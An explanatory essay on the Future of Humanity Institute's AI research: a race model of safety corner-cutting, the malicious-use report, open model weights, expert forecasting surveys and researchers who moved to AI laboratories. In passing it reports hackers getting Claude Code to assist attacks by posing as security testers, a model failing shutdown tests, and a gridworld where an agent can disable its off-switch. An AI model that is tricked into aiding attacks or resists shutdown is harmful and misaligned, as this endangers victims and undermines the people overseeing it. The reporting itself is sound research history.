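A laboratory might publish its science freely at first and stop as the final stage of AI development approaches. Bostrom sees the appeal, since most of what the laboratory publishes today would have spread by then anyway. But if the laboratory can stop whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that others will share in the benefits of advanced AI, and that guarantee was one of the main reasons for being open. OpenAI did become more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety.

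The importance of these considerations depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want superintelligence sooner, if it would extend lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks modest changes in openness would not alter the date much, so the closeness of the race matters more to someone who values future generations equally.

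### A race between two teams

FHI researchers had already built a mathematical model of such a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that the first team to build a true AI gets an enormous advantage and that teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
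- μ (mu) is the highest possible capability. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s*, giving the winner a payoff of 1 and every other team 1 − *e*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everybody gets 0. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

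With two teams, *e* at 1 and μ at 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But one in ten of its wins would then be a disaster, so its chance of building a working AI would fall to just over 49 per cent.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each sets its safety at half its capability in equilibrium. A weaker team chooses less safety because it knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. If the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the teams choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.6. The stronger team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

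If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one knows that its lead is only 0.3. Its rival can overtake it by choosing a level of safety more than 0.3 lower, and will do so whenever it can, because losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team is secure only if it cuts its own safety to 0.3, since the rival can't go below zero. It wins again, but the chance of disaster is now 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

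More information does not always hurt. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the leader would be ahead by 1.2 and could be completely safe, whereas without knowing this it would still run a risk of 25 per cent. Knowing about rivals makes an even race more dangerous and an uneven one safer. The formulas in the paper give the average risk over all possible capabilities:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Highest capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
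|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge for two teams with high enmity when skill matters a lot, but safer in the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters little. Adding teams usually increases the danger, though it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot.

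The second row is relevant to Bostrom's argument about openness. He expects shared code to reduce the differences in capability between developers, which corresponds to a smaller μ in the model. Halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk sharply, regardless of what the teams know.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But they recognise that secrecy, which lowers the risk in some cases, also makes trust harder to build. Keeping everyone ignorant would also be hard. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to being that ignorant, because nobody knew how difficult AI would be or which methods would work, but developers today can compare their systems on public tests.

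The model's weakest assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to be effective at all. A company whose self-driving cars keep crashing won't win the market. Someone also proposed adding a government regulator, which the model lacks. The percentages are not estimates of any real danger, since nobody has measured *e* or μ for actual companies. These objections don't refute the model's basic mechanism, which is that a leader with a small lead over a hostile rival has a reason to cut corners, and both of them can know it.

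### From a workshop on bad actors to a report on misuse

In February 2017 FHI held a workshop in Oxford, titled "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence", about people who might want to cause a disaster, which nobody in the race model does. Its partners were Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme-funded Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More than thirty experts attended, from fields including cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. FHI's Miles Brundage was one of the chairs.

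A year later Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018) published the results and their own further research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents and races between developers, which they regarded as serious but separate problems.

Their argument starts from a trade-off criminals face between how many people they target and how well they tailor each attack. Suppose a fraudster can write eight personal emails a day, each with a one in ten chance of success, or send 10,000 identical ones, each with a one in 10,000 chance. Either way, the fraudster gets about one victim a day. A program that wrote 10,000 personal emails a day would find 500 victims a day even if its emails worked only half as well as the handwritten ones. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies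 to any attack now limited by the skilled labour it takes. More people could carry out such attacks, more often, and against targets who were not worth the effort before.

Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that no person could carry out, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and attacks on AI systems themselves. For example, someone might alter a few pixels in the image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. They sorted the threats into three domains:

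| Domain | Example of a threat | Why defence is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Automated hacking and personalised fraud | Many people and small firms use old, insecure systems |
| Physical security | Drones or robots that find and attack a person | Physical defences are expensive, and an attack can happen anywhere |
| Political security | Faked videos, targeted propaganda, mass surveillance | People are harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion |

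In one of their fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot slips into a ministry among identical machines, sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister, and then explodes. In another, the police arrest a man at work because a program has flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs for a protest. The second scenario complicates the word "malicious", because the attacker may be the state. Better policing tools can help stop terrorists, but they don't protect citizens from a government that misuses them.

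They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider misuse when choosing projects and warn people who might be affected. They also wanted the field to borrow methods from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They called for a wider range of people to join the discussion.

Brundage and colleagues presented their more controversial ideas as topics for further study. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, share certain results only with trusted groups, or offer an AI system as a service without revealing how it works. Bostrom had argued that openness might become dangerous near the end of the race, but misuse is a reason to hold back some research much earlier. Brundage and colleagues doubted, however, that keeping code secret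 would stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it. They also warned companies against using security as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

### How the forecasts have fared

When the report came out, its co-authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They relied instead on demonstrations by security researchers. In one, an AI system wrote personalised tweets that persuaded many people to click on a link. In a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

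The forecasts about impersonation have held up best. Brundage and colleagues expected imitation voices to become indistinguishable from real ones, and thought a program might eventually pass for another person in a video call. In 2019 an insurer reported that fraudsters had copied a chief executive's voice to obtain about €220,000 from a British energy company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting with faked versions of senior colleagues. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary.

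Automated hacking took longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work. This is the company's own account, but it closely matches the report's forecast that AI would ease attackers' shortage of skilled labour. The attacks came more than seven years after the report, outside the five-year period it considered.

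The physical forecasts are harder to judge. Cheap drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, but soldiers have piloted most of them, so they fall short of a robot that finds its own victim. Brundage and colleagues had already noted that armed groups were using drones without AI. Political effects are also hard to measure, because a fake can reach millions of people without changing how any of them votes.

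These cases prove that attackers use AI, but establishing the report's broader claim, that attacks in general would become more effective and harder to trace, would require reliable figures for all attacks, including undiscovered ones. Defenders also use AI, and Brundage and colleagues left open which side would gain more in the long run. In a paper that GovAI lists among its research for 2018, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attackers and defenders shifts as both invest more. For software, extra effort may at first help attackers, who need only one flaw, and later help defenders, who may eventually find and repair nearly all flaws.

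### The case for open models

Selling AI as a service, one of the ideas in the misuse report, became the usual way to offer the most capable language models. Because Anthropic kept its model on its own computers, it could see what the hackers were doing and close their accounts. This arrangement did not prevent the attack, because the hackers got the model to help by falsely claiming to be carrying out legitimate security tests.

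Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. Bostrom's paper deals with openness about science and source code. He expected computing power and data to be the main remaining advantages if everyone had the same code. Developers use computing power and data to produce weights, so publishing the weights gives away part of those advantages as well.

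In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its model R1 and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Rivals could then build on R1, which is the kind of closer competition that Bostrom expected from openness. But keeping o1's weights and methods secret had not given OpenAI a long lead, since DeepSeek caught up about four months after the first version of o1 appeared.

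Supporters of open models can point to benefits that Bostrom recognised. Outside researchers can examine a model's inner workings instead of relying on what its developer chooses to reveal, and a hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. Openness also gives a few companies less power over everyone else. The main objection is that release can't be undone. People can retrain an open model to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer can't fix faults in copies that others have already downloaded.

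In the 2026 shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, the open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop far more often than the best closed models. One model is very little evidence about open models, and publishing the weights did not cause the failures. But a company can replace a faulty model on its own servers, while people may go on using a faulty open model for years. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, so a person can consistently support releasing today's open models and oppose releasing far more capable ones.

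### What a good policy should achieve

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, asked what any good policy on superintelligence should achieve. They later revised the paper and added the subtitle "A Vector Field Approach". A vector field gives a direction for every point on a map. Similarly, the paper suggests how people with different political views should each shift from their starting positions when the subject is superintelligence rather than, say, transport. It doesn't propose a single ideal policy.

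They get these directions by listing what would be unusual about superintelligence and asking what each feature makes more important than it is in ordinary politics. The published version has four groups of criteria:

| Group | Unusual feature | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Huge gains are possible, but so is a catastrophe | Progress, safety, and the ability to coordinate worldwide if survival requires it |
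| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, and there may be vast wealth to share | A share for everyone, generosity where it costs little, and respect for existing expectations |
| Population | Digital minds might matter morally and be easy to copy | Preventing their mistreatment and managing their numbers |
| Process | Events may be fast and unfamiliar | Technical understanding, quick decisions and a willingness to adapt |

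The case for generosity is the easiest to put in numbers. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, one per cent of it would be ten times today's whole economy. Someone who now opposes giving a tenth of their income to strangers might accept giving them a hundredth of that new wealth, because the gift would be so small compared with what remained.

But the criteria can conflict. Fast progress may leave less time for safety, and a body strong enough to coordinate the whole world might abuse its power. The paper is more useful for checking whether a proposal has left something out than for choosing between two proposals with different faults. Anyone who considers superintelligence very unlikely has little reason to use the paper.

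In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe argued that AI might surpass people in strategically important areas within decades and transform international politics. He wanted urgent research on humanity's deepest interests in such a period, how states were likely to behave, and the best strategies for a good outcome. He was drafting a fuller agenda by the third quarter of that year and published it in 2018 as *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*.

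The agenda has three main parts. "The technical landscape" covers what AI may be able to do, how quickly, and how hard it will be to make safe. "AI politics" covers how governments, companies and the public will act, and "ideal governance" covers what they should aim for and which institutions could achieve it. In the race model, for example, a technical researcher might try to find out how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. A politics researcher might ask what makes two governments hostile enough to take that risk, and a governance researcher might look for an agreement that each government could check the other was keeping. Brundage had begun a paper on such agreements in mid-2017.

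Dafoe mostly asked questions and pointed to existing work on them. This was reasonable for a new field, but such research takes years. Bostrom's project on unexpectedly early AI and Owen Cotton-Barratt's workshop on quick responses to it addressed the possibility that there would not be that much time. The institute described the workshop's aims but not its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt also gave a talk that year on how uncertainty about timing should affect what people do now. A plan for early AI can be worth making even if early AI is unlikely, because there would be no time to make one after it arrived.

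### Advice to governments

FHI reported that Dafoe and Brundage wrote its evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and that Brundage addressed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of members of both Houses, on 11 September 2017. Bostrom spoke that year to the G30, a group of senior financiers and economists, and to the heads of leading Chinese technology firms. In 2018 Dafoe appeared before the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence.

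It is hard to tell what difference this made, because the Lords committee heard from many people. In April 2018 it concluded that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage. This may not have disappointed FHI's researchers, since the misuse report had also urged governments not to impede research without a comparable benefit.

The donor who compared AI safety organisations at the end of 2016 thought pressing governments to act was a mistake. The donor accepted that there was a good case for regulation in principle, because AI developers could impose irreversible harm on everyone else. But governments usually consult experts when making technical policy, so the donor expected nothing useful until leading AI researchers agreed that there was a problem. Campaigning before then might look like ignorant opposition to genetically modified food or nuclear power. Researchers who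 came to see safety as a burden imposed by outsiders would be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the rules might not work. Nuclear power was the only field the donor could think of where scientists were fairly content with strict safety rules, and many of the people who first raised concerns there had been scientists.

This objection applies more to public campaigns than to most of what FHI did. Participants at the 2017 workshop similarly feared that poorly informed rules and researchers' reluctance to discuss misuse would reinforce each other. The report's first two recommendations were meant to prevent this by bringing policymakers and researchers together early. Several of its co-authors worked in AI, including three at OpenAI.

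Expert opinion did shift. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Others, such as Yann LeCun, strongly disagreed. The European Union had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, so governments may legislate before the experts agree. However, the donor's claim was about useful laws, and people still argue about whether the Act is useful.

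## When did AI researchers expect machines to outperform people, and how has the forecast fared?

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) helped to survey machine-learning researchers about when very capable machines will arrive, which partly determines how urgently governments and laboratories need to act. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that those surveyed saw, on average, a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, or by 2061. The paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

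FHI did only part of the work on the survey. Its main partner was AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Katja Grace leads. Of the five authors, Grace belonged to both organisations, John Salvatier to AI Impacts, Owain Evans to FHI, Allan Dafoe to FHI and Yale, and Baobao Zhang to Yale. They did not state who did what, but they thanked Nick Bostrom for inspiring the survey. FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it. AI Impacts has led the three later rounds, so FHI mainly helped to start the survey.

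### How the survey worked

In May and June 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) answered. The questionnaire took about twelve minutes, and each person saw a random selection of the questions.

The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This was stricter than the definition in an earlier FHI survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine that only matched an average accountant might meet the earlier definition but not the later one.

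Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. Some named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such machines, while others gave the probability of having them within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves:

*P*(*t*) = [*F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *F*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + … + *F*<sub>n</sub>(*t*)] / *n*

Here *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) is the first person's probability that the machines will exist within *t* years, and *n* is the number of people. The headline figure is the *t* at which the average probability *P* reaches 50 per cent. If three people give probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent for 2061, the average is 50 per cent, though two of them strongly disagree with that figure.

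The average forecast also gave a 10 per cent chance of machines outperforming people within only nine years, the kind of possibility that FHI's 2017 workshop on unexpectedly fast progress was meant to address. But the typical researcher may not have believed this, since the average would be the same if one in ten were certain of it and the other nine thought it impossible.

The largest disagreement was between regions. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those from North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. The regional gap almost disappeared for truck driving (10.2 years and 10.6), so the two groups disagreed mostly about the distant future. A sample with more researchers from North America would therefore have produced a later date than the overall figure of 45 years.

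### Every task, or every job?

The team instead asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of this within 122 years, or by 2138.

This makes little sense beside the first answer. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. Full automation in this sense can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it 77 years later. They also expected it to take 80 years (Europe), 109 (Asia) or 124 (North America) before machines could replace AI researchers, though AI research is surely among the tasks they expected machines to master in 45 years.

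Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge, whom they would rather see replaced late or never, while "task" suggests something on a screen, but nobody has established this. In the latest round, the gap between the forecasts for occupations and tasks was still 56 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the survey team could not fully explain it.

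Smaller changes in wording also affected the forecasts. People asked for years gave dates roughly 30 per cent nearer than people asked for probabilities, and Grace and colleagues averaged the two because they had no good evidence about which was more accurate. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question suggested. Only 39 per cent said they had thought a lot or a great deal about when such machines would arrive. Planning around either 2061 or 2138 would be a mistake. It is safer to compare answers to an identically worded question over several years.

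### Good and bad outcomes

Respondents also estimated the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. Their median probabilities were 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 per cent for a good one, 20 per cent for a neutral one, 10 per cent for a bad one and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction". These add up to 80 per cent rather than 100 because each is the median for a separate part of the question. The median probability that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence was only 10 per cent.

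The survey included an extract from Stuart Russell's argument that highly capable machines with the wrong goals could be dangerous. Seventy per cent of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent considered that problem less valuable to work on now than others in the field. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and 12 per cent wanted less. FHI could fairly claim support for its subject among mainstream researchers, though few of them thought it urgent.

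### Six forecasts and what happened

The survey also asked about 32 narrower achievements. Respondents expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years, by mid-2026. For six of them, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50 per cent.

| Task | Forecast | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Nearly met in 2019 |
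| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met at about the right time |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Apparently met about 25 years early |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Open |

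In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. A few players still ranked above it, and the survey question was about the best players. Robots were further from matching people at folding laundry. In 2022, a robot system called SpeedFolding set a record of 30 to 40 garments an hour, or at least a minute and a half for each, which is too slow for a job at a clothes shop. Companies have since released videos of more capable robots, but these are not timed comparisons with shop staff.

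Jianhao Yan and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 made about as many translation errors as junior professional translators. The survey required only the skill of a fluent person with no training, but for most popular languages and most kinds of text, which is far more than one experiment can cover.

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement US History exam, which includes essays. The survey also required the essay to pass "plagiarism detectors". In 2016 that meant software that looks for copied passages, which a newly written essay passes easily. A teacher today might take it to include software that looks for machine-written text, in which case whether the essay passes depends on the detector.

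The forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The company ran the test itself, and not under the conditions students face, but the forecast of 2050 for the Putnam still looks far too late.

Research is harder to judge. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. To meet the survey's definition, a machine must choose the theorems as well as prove them, do so "routinely and autonomously", and reach the standard of the top journals. Referees will need time to decide whether the manuscripts reach that standard, and the release doesn't show how much people helped to select the problems.

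Six tasks out of 32 are too few to score the whole survey. An early arrival is also not always an error, because about half of the tasks should arrive before their 50 per cent dates if the forecasts were well judged. The sizes of the errors are more informative, with forecasts reasonably close for language, decades too late for competition mathematics and too early for a household chore.

### The later rounds

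AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran the most recent round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's dates for that round come from Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every job |
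|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio puts the 2022 date at 2059, a year earlier than the 2023 results imply. Either way, the first forecast hardly changed over six years of progress, while the second moved 26 years further into the future. Both then moved much earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 round invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, which may explain some of the change. But both forecasts moved earlier together, and did so again in 2024 with the same six venues, so a real change of opinion is more likely.

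Forecasts for particular tasks changed by different amounts. In 2016, researchers expected a machine to be able to write a *New York Times* bestseller in 33 years, or by 2049. By 2023, the forecast was about seven years, or around 2030, according to IT Brew (2024). The forecast for a machine-made song that listeners couldn't tell from a particular artist's new work fell from 10.8 years to about four, so the expected date stayed at about 2027.

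Researchers also became more worried. In 2023 the survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, which was higher because a minority gave large numbers. In the 2024 round the median doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. Support for more safety research reached 72 per cent, but 34 per cent preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent preferred slower. More respondents were seriously concerned about false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46 per cent).

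### Who answers, and do they know?

The response rate has fallen from 21 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. People who don't respond could hold different views. Grace and colleagues looked up 399 researchers who had not answered the first survey and called their differences from respondents small, but these researchers averaged 4,528 citations, against 2,741 for those who answered. Citation counts didn't predict respondents' forecasts, so this imbalance probably had little effect on the results.

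A more specific objection is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer. In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that the team paid people to take part, and that 95 per cent of those who answered a question in 2023 finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as everybody else. By contrast, in the self-selected audience at a Harvard event on the subject, the median member put the risk at between 40 and 60 per cent before hearing the speakers.

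Her reply does not address a bias that would remain even if everybody answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people may go into AI because they expect it to succeed. The survey also under-represents the leading companies, whose researchers now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Some of those researchers are more alarmed than the median respondent. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

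The other main criticism is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. The 2017 paper cites Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts did worse than crude extrapolation from past trends. It argues in reply that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over the long run, and that the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than one randomly chosen person's guess. However, averaging can't remove an error that most people share, and the Putnam forecast seems to have been such an error.

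Professional forecasters have not clearly done better than AI experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, but by less than "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Yet superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on one measure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They predicted that AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030.

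Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems a company would prefer to the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The 2016 respondents expected that job to be automated around the end of the century or later. The newer forecast comes from a handful of people using their own model, which they warn may contain errors.

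Grace regards the numbers in her surveys as rough estimates and doesn't recommend acting on the exact figures. But people used to say that nobody who worked on AI was worried about it, and a survey of opinion can refute that even if all its forecast dates turn out to be wrong.

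## Which researchers moved to DeepMind and other laboratories, and what followed?

DeepMind worked more closely with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) than any other AI company did. In 2016, researchers from the two organisations met every week and held a monthly seminar. At one seminar, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his models of agents, and Owain Evans of FHI led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Berkeley in which a robot assumes a person is trying to teach it.

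The partnership also produced papers, of which the best known was Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on interruption. The Future of Humanity Institute noted that DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had both pinned tweets about it. At the conference where that work appeared, Jan Leike won the prize for best student paper for work with Orseau and two academics on Thompson sampling. In this method, an agent picks a theory of its surroundings at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts on it for a while. They proved that such an agent eventually does about as well as possible in a very wide range of environments.

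In 2017 Armstrong had several projects with DeepMind researchers, and Toby Ord and Eric Drexler worked with the company too. FHI therefore relied on an AI developer for co-authors while studying how such developers might behave in a race. Researchers moved only from FHI to DeepMind, since none of those FHI reported hiring in 2016 and 2017 came from the company.

### Who left, and for where

The table covers people who worked on AI at FHI in 2016 or 2017. It separates employees from associates, students and interns, because an intern who finishes after a few months has not left a job.

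| Name | Position at FHI | Next step | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Staff for part of 2016, then associate | DeepMind, 2016 | OpenAI, 2021; Anthropic, May 2024 |
| Miles Brundage | Staff, 2016–2018 | OpenAI, 2018 | Left in October 2024; founded a non-profit |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Staff until mid-2017 | Doctorate at Oxford | DeepMind |
| Stuart Armstrong | Staff from 2011 | Co-founded a start-up | Still there when Ough wrote |
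| Owain Evans | Staff from 2015 | Founded a non-profit in Berkeley | |
| Eric Drexler | Staff | Research on AI governance and strategy | |
| Allan Dafoe | Associate, then director of GovAI | DeepMind, 2021 | |
| Jade Leung | Doctoral student, then GovAI | OpenAI | UK government, 2023 |
| David Abel | Intern, 2016 | Doctorate at Brown University | DeepMind |
| William Saunders | Intern, 2017 | Ought, a research non-profit | OpenAI, until February 2024 |
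| Girish Sastry | Intern, 2017 | OpenAI | |
| Clare Lyle | Intern, 2017 | Doctorate at Oxford | DeepMind |

Nine of the twelve eventually worked at DeepMind or OpenAI. Leike and Brundage went straight to these companies from research posts at FHI, and Dafoe and Leung went from GovAI, which was FHI's governance group until 2021. Researchers did not leave for these companies in large numbers in 2017. FHI announced four departures in the middle two quarters of that year. Farquhar began his doctorate, Kathryn Mecrow joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, Kyle Scott went to a non-profit in Berkeley, and Niel Bowerman left for a project to improve the American government's decisions on AI.

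### Leike and learning from human judgments

Leike had just finished a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning when FHI hired him. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, calls his time there a "brief postdoc", and MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says it lasted six months. His move to DeepMind mattered to both employers because their teams were tiny. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. If Leike was one of them, he made up at least a quarter of the team, and FHI had lost one of its four technical researchers.

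He kept his affiliation and went on working with Armstrong on value learning. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him back at FHI in January 2018, discussing AI safety with Ben Garfinkel and others.

At DeepMind he moved from proving theorems to running experiments. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and four colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, on training agents by asking people to compare recordings of the agents' behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

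In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike explained how the method can fail. If people stop giving feedback while the agent is still learning, the agent gets into situations that the "reward predictor", the part that has learned to score behaviour as people would, was not trained on. The predictor still gives confident scores, but they are often wrong, and the agent learns to do strange things that score well. In the video game Pong, for example, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies went on and on.

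Somebody therefore has to keep watching the agent, and Leike wanted to know when it should ask for more feedback, and about which parts of its behaviour. He had already studied a simpler version of this question with Evans and David Krueger, in their 2016 paper about agents that accept a penalty to see their reward. Krueger also co-wrote Leike's next major paper at DeepMind, in 2018, so some of FHI's research continued there with the same people.

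The interruption work also continued there. At the end of 2017, Leike, Orseau, Victoria Krakovna and others released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, eight small environments for testing agents. In several of them, the agent receives a reward, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, measures what the researchers actually want. In one, the agent must walk down a corridor where it has an even chance of being stopped, but it can take a short detour to press a button that disables the stopping mechanism. Pressing the button earns the agent more reward but a worse hidden score. The researchers tested two of the best learning programs of the time, and neither solved the eight environments satisfactorily.

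Leike was working mainly on recursive reward modelling by the time the Future of Life Institute interviewed him about his research. This means training AI assistants to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. For instance, a person may be unable to find a fault in a very long program but can check one that an assistant has pointed out.

Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 and became its head of alignment. His group and others there applied the method from the backflip experiments to language models. In the InstructGPT paper, people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Leike lists InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4 among his projects. FHI deserves only a small share of the credit, since Leike had already left the institute when he began the work on human preferences, and Christiano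 was the first author of the paper on that work.

Researchers disagree about whether the method made the world safer. It makes models more likely to do what their users ask and to refuse dangerous requests. It also made them much easier to sell, which some safety researchers think intensified the race between companies. Christiano has acknowledged this downside, but argues that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on harder problems.

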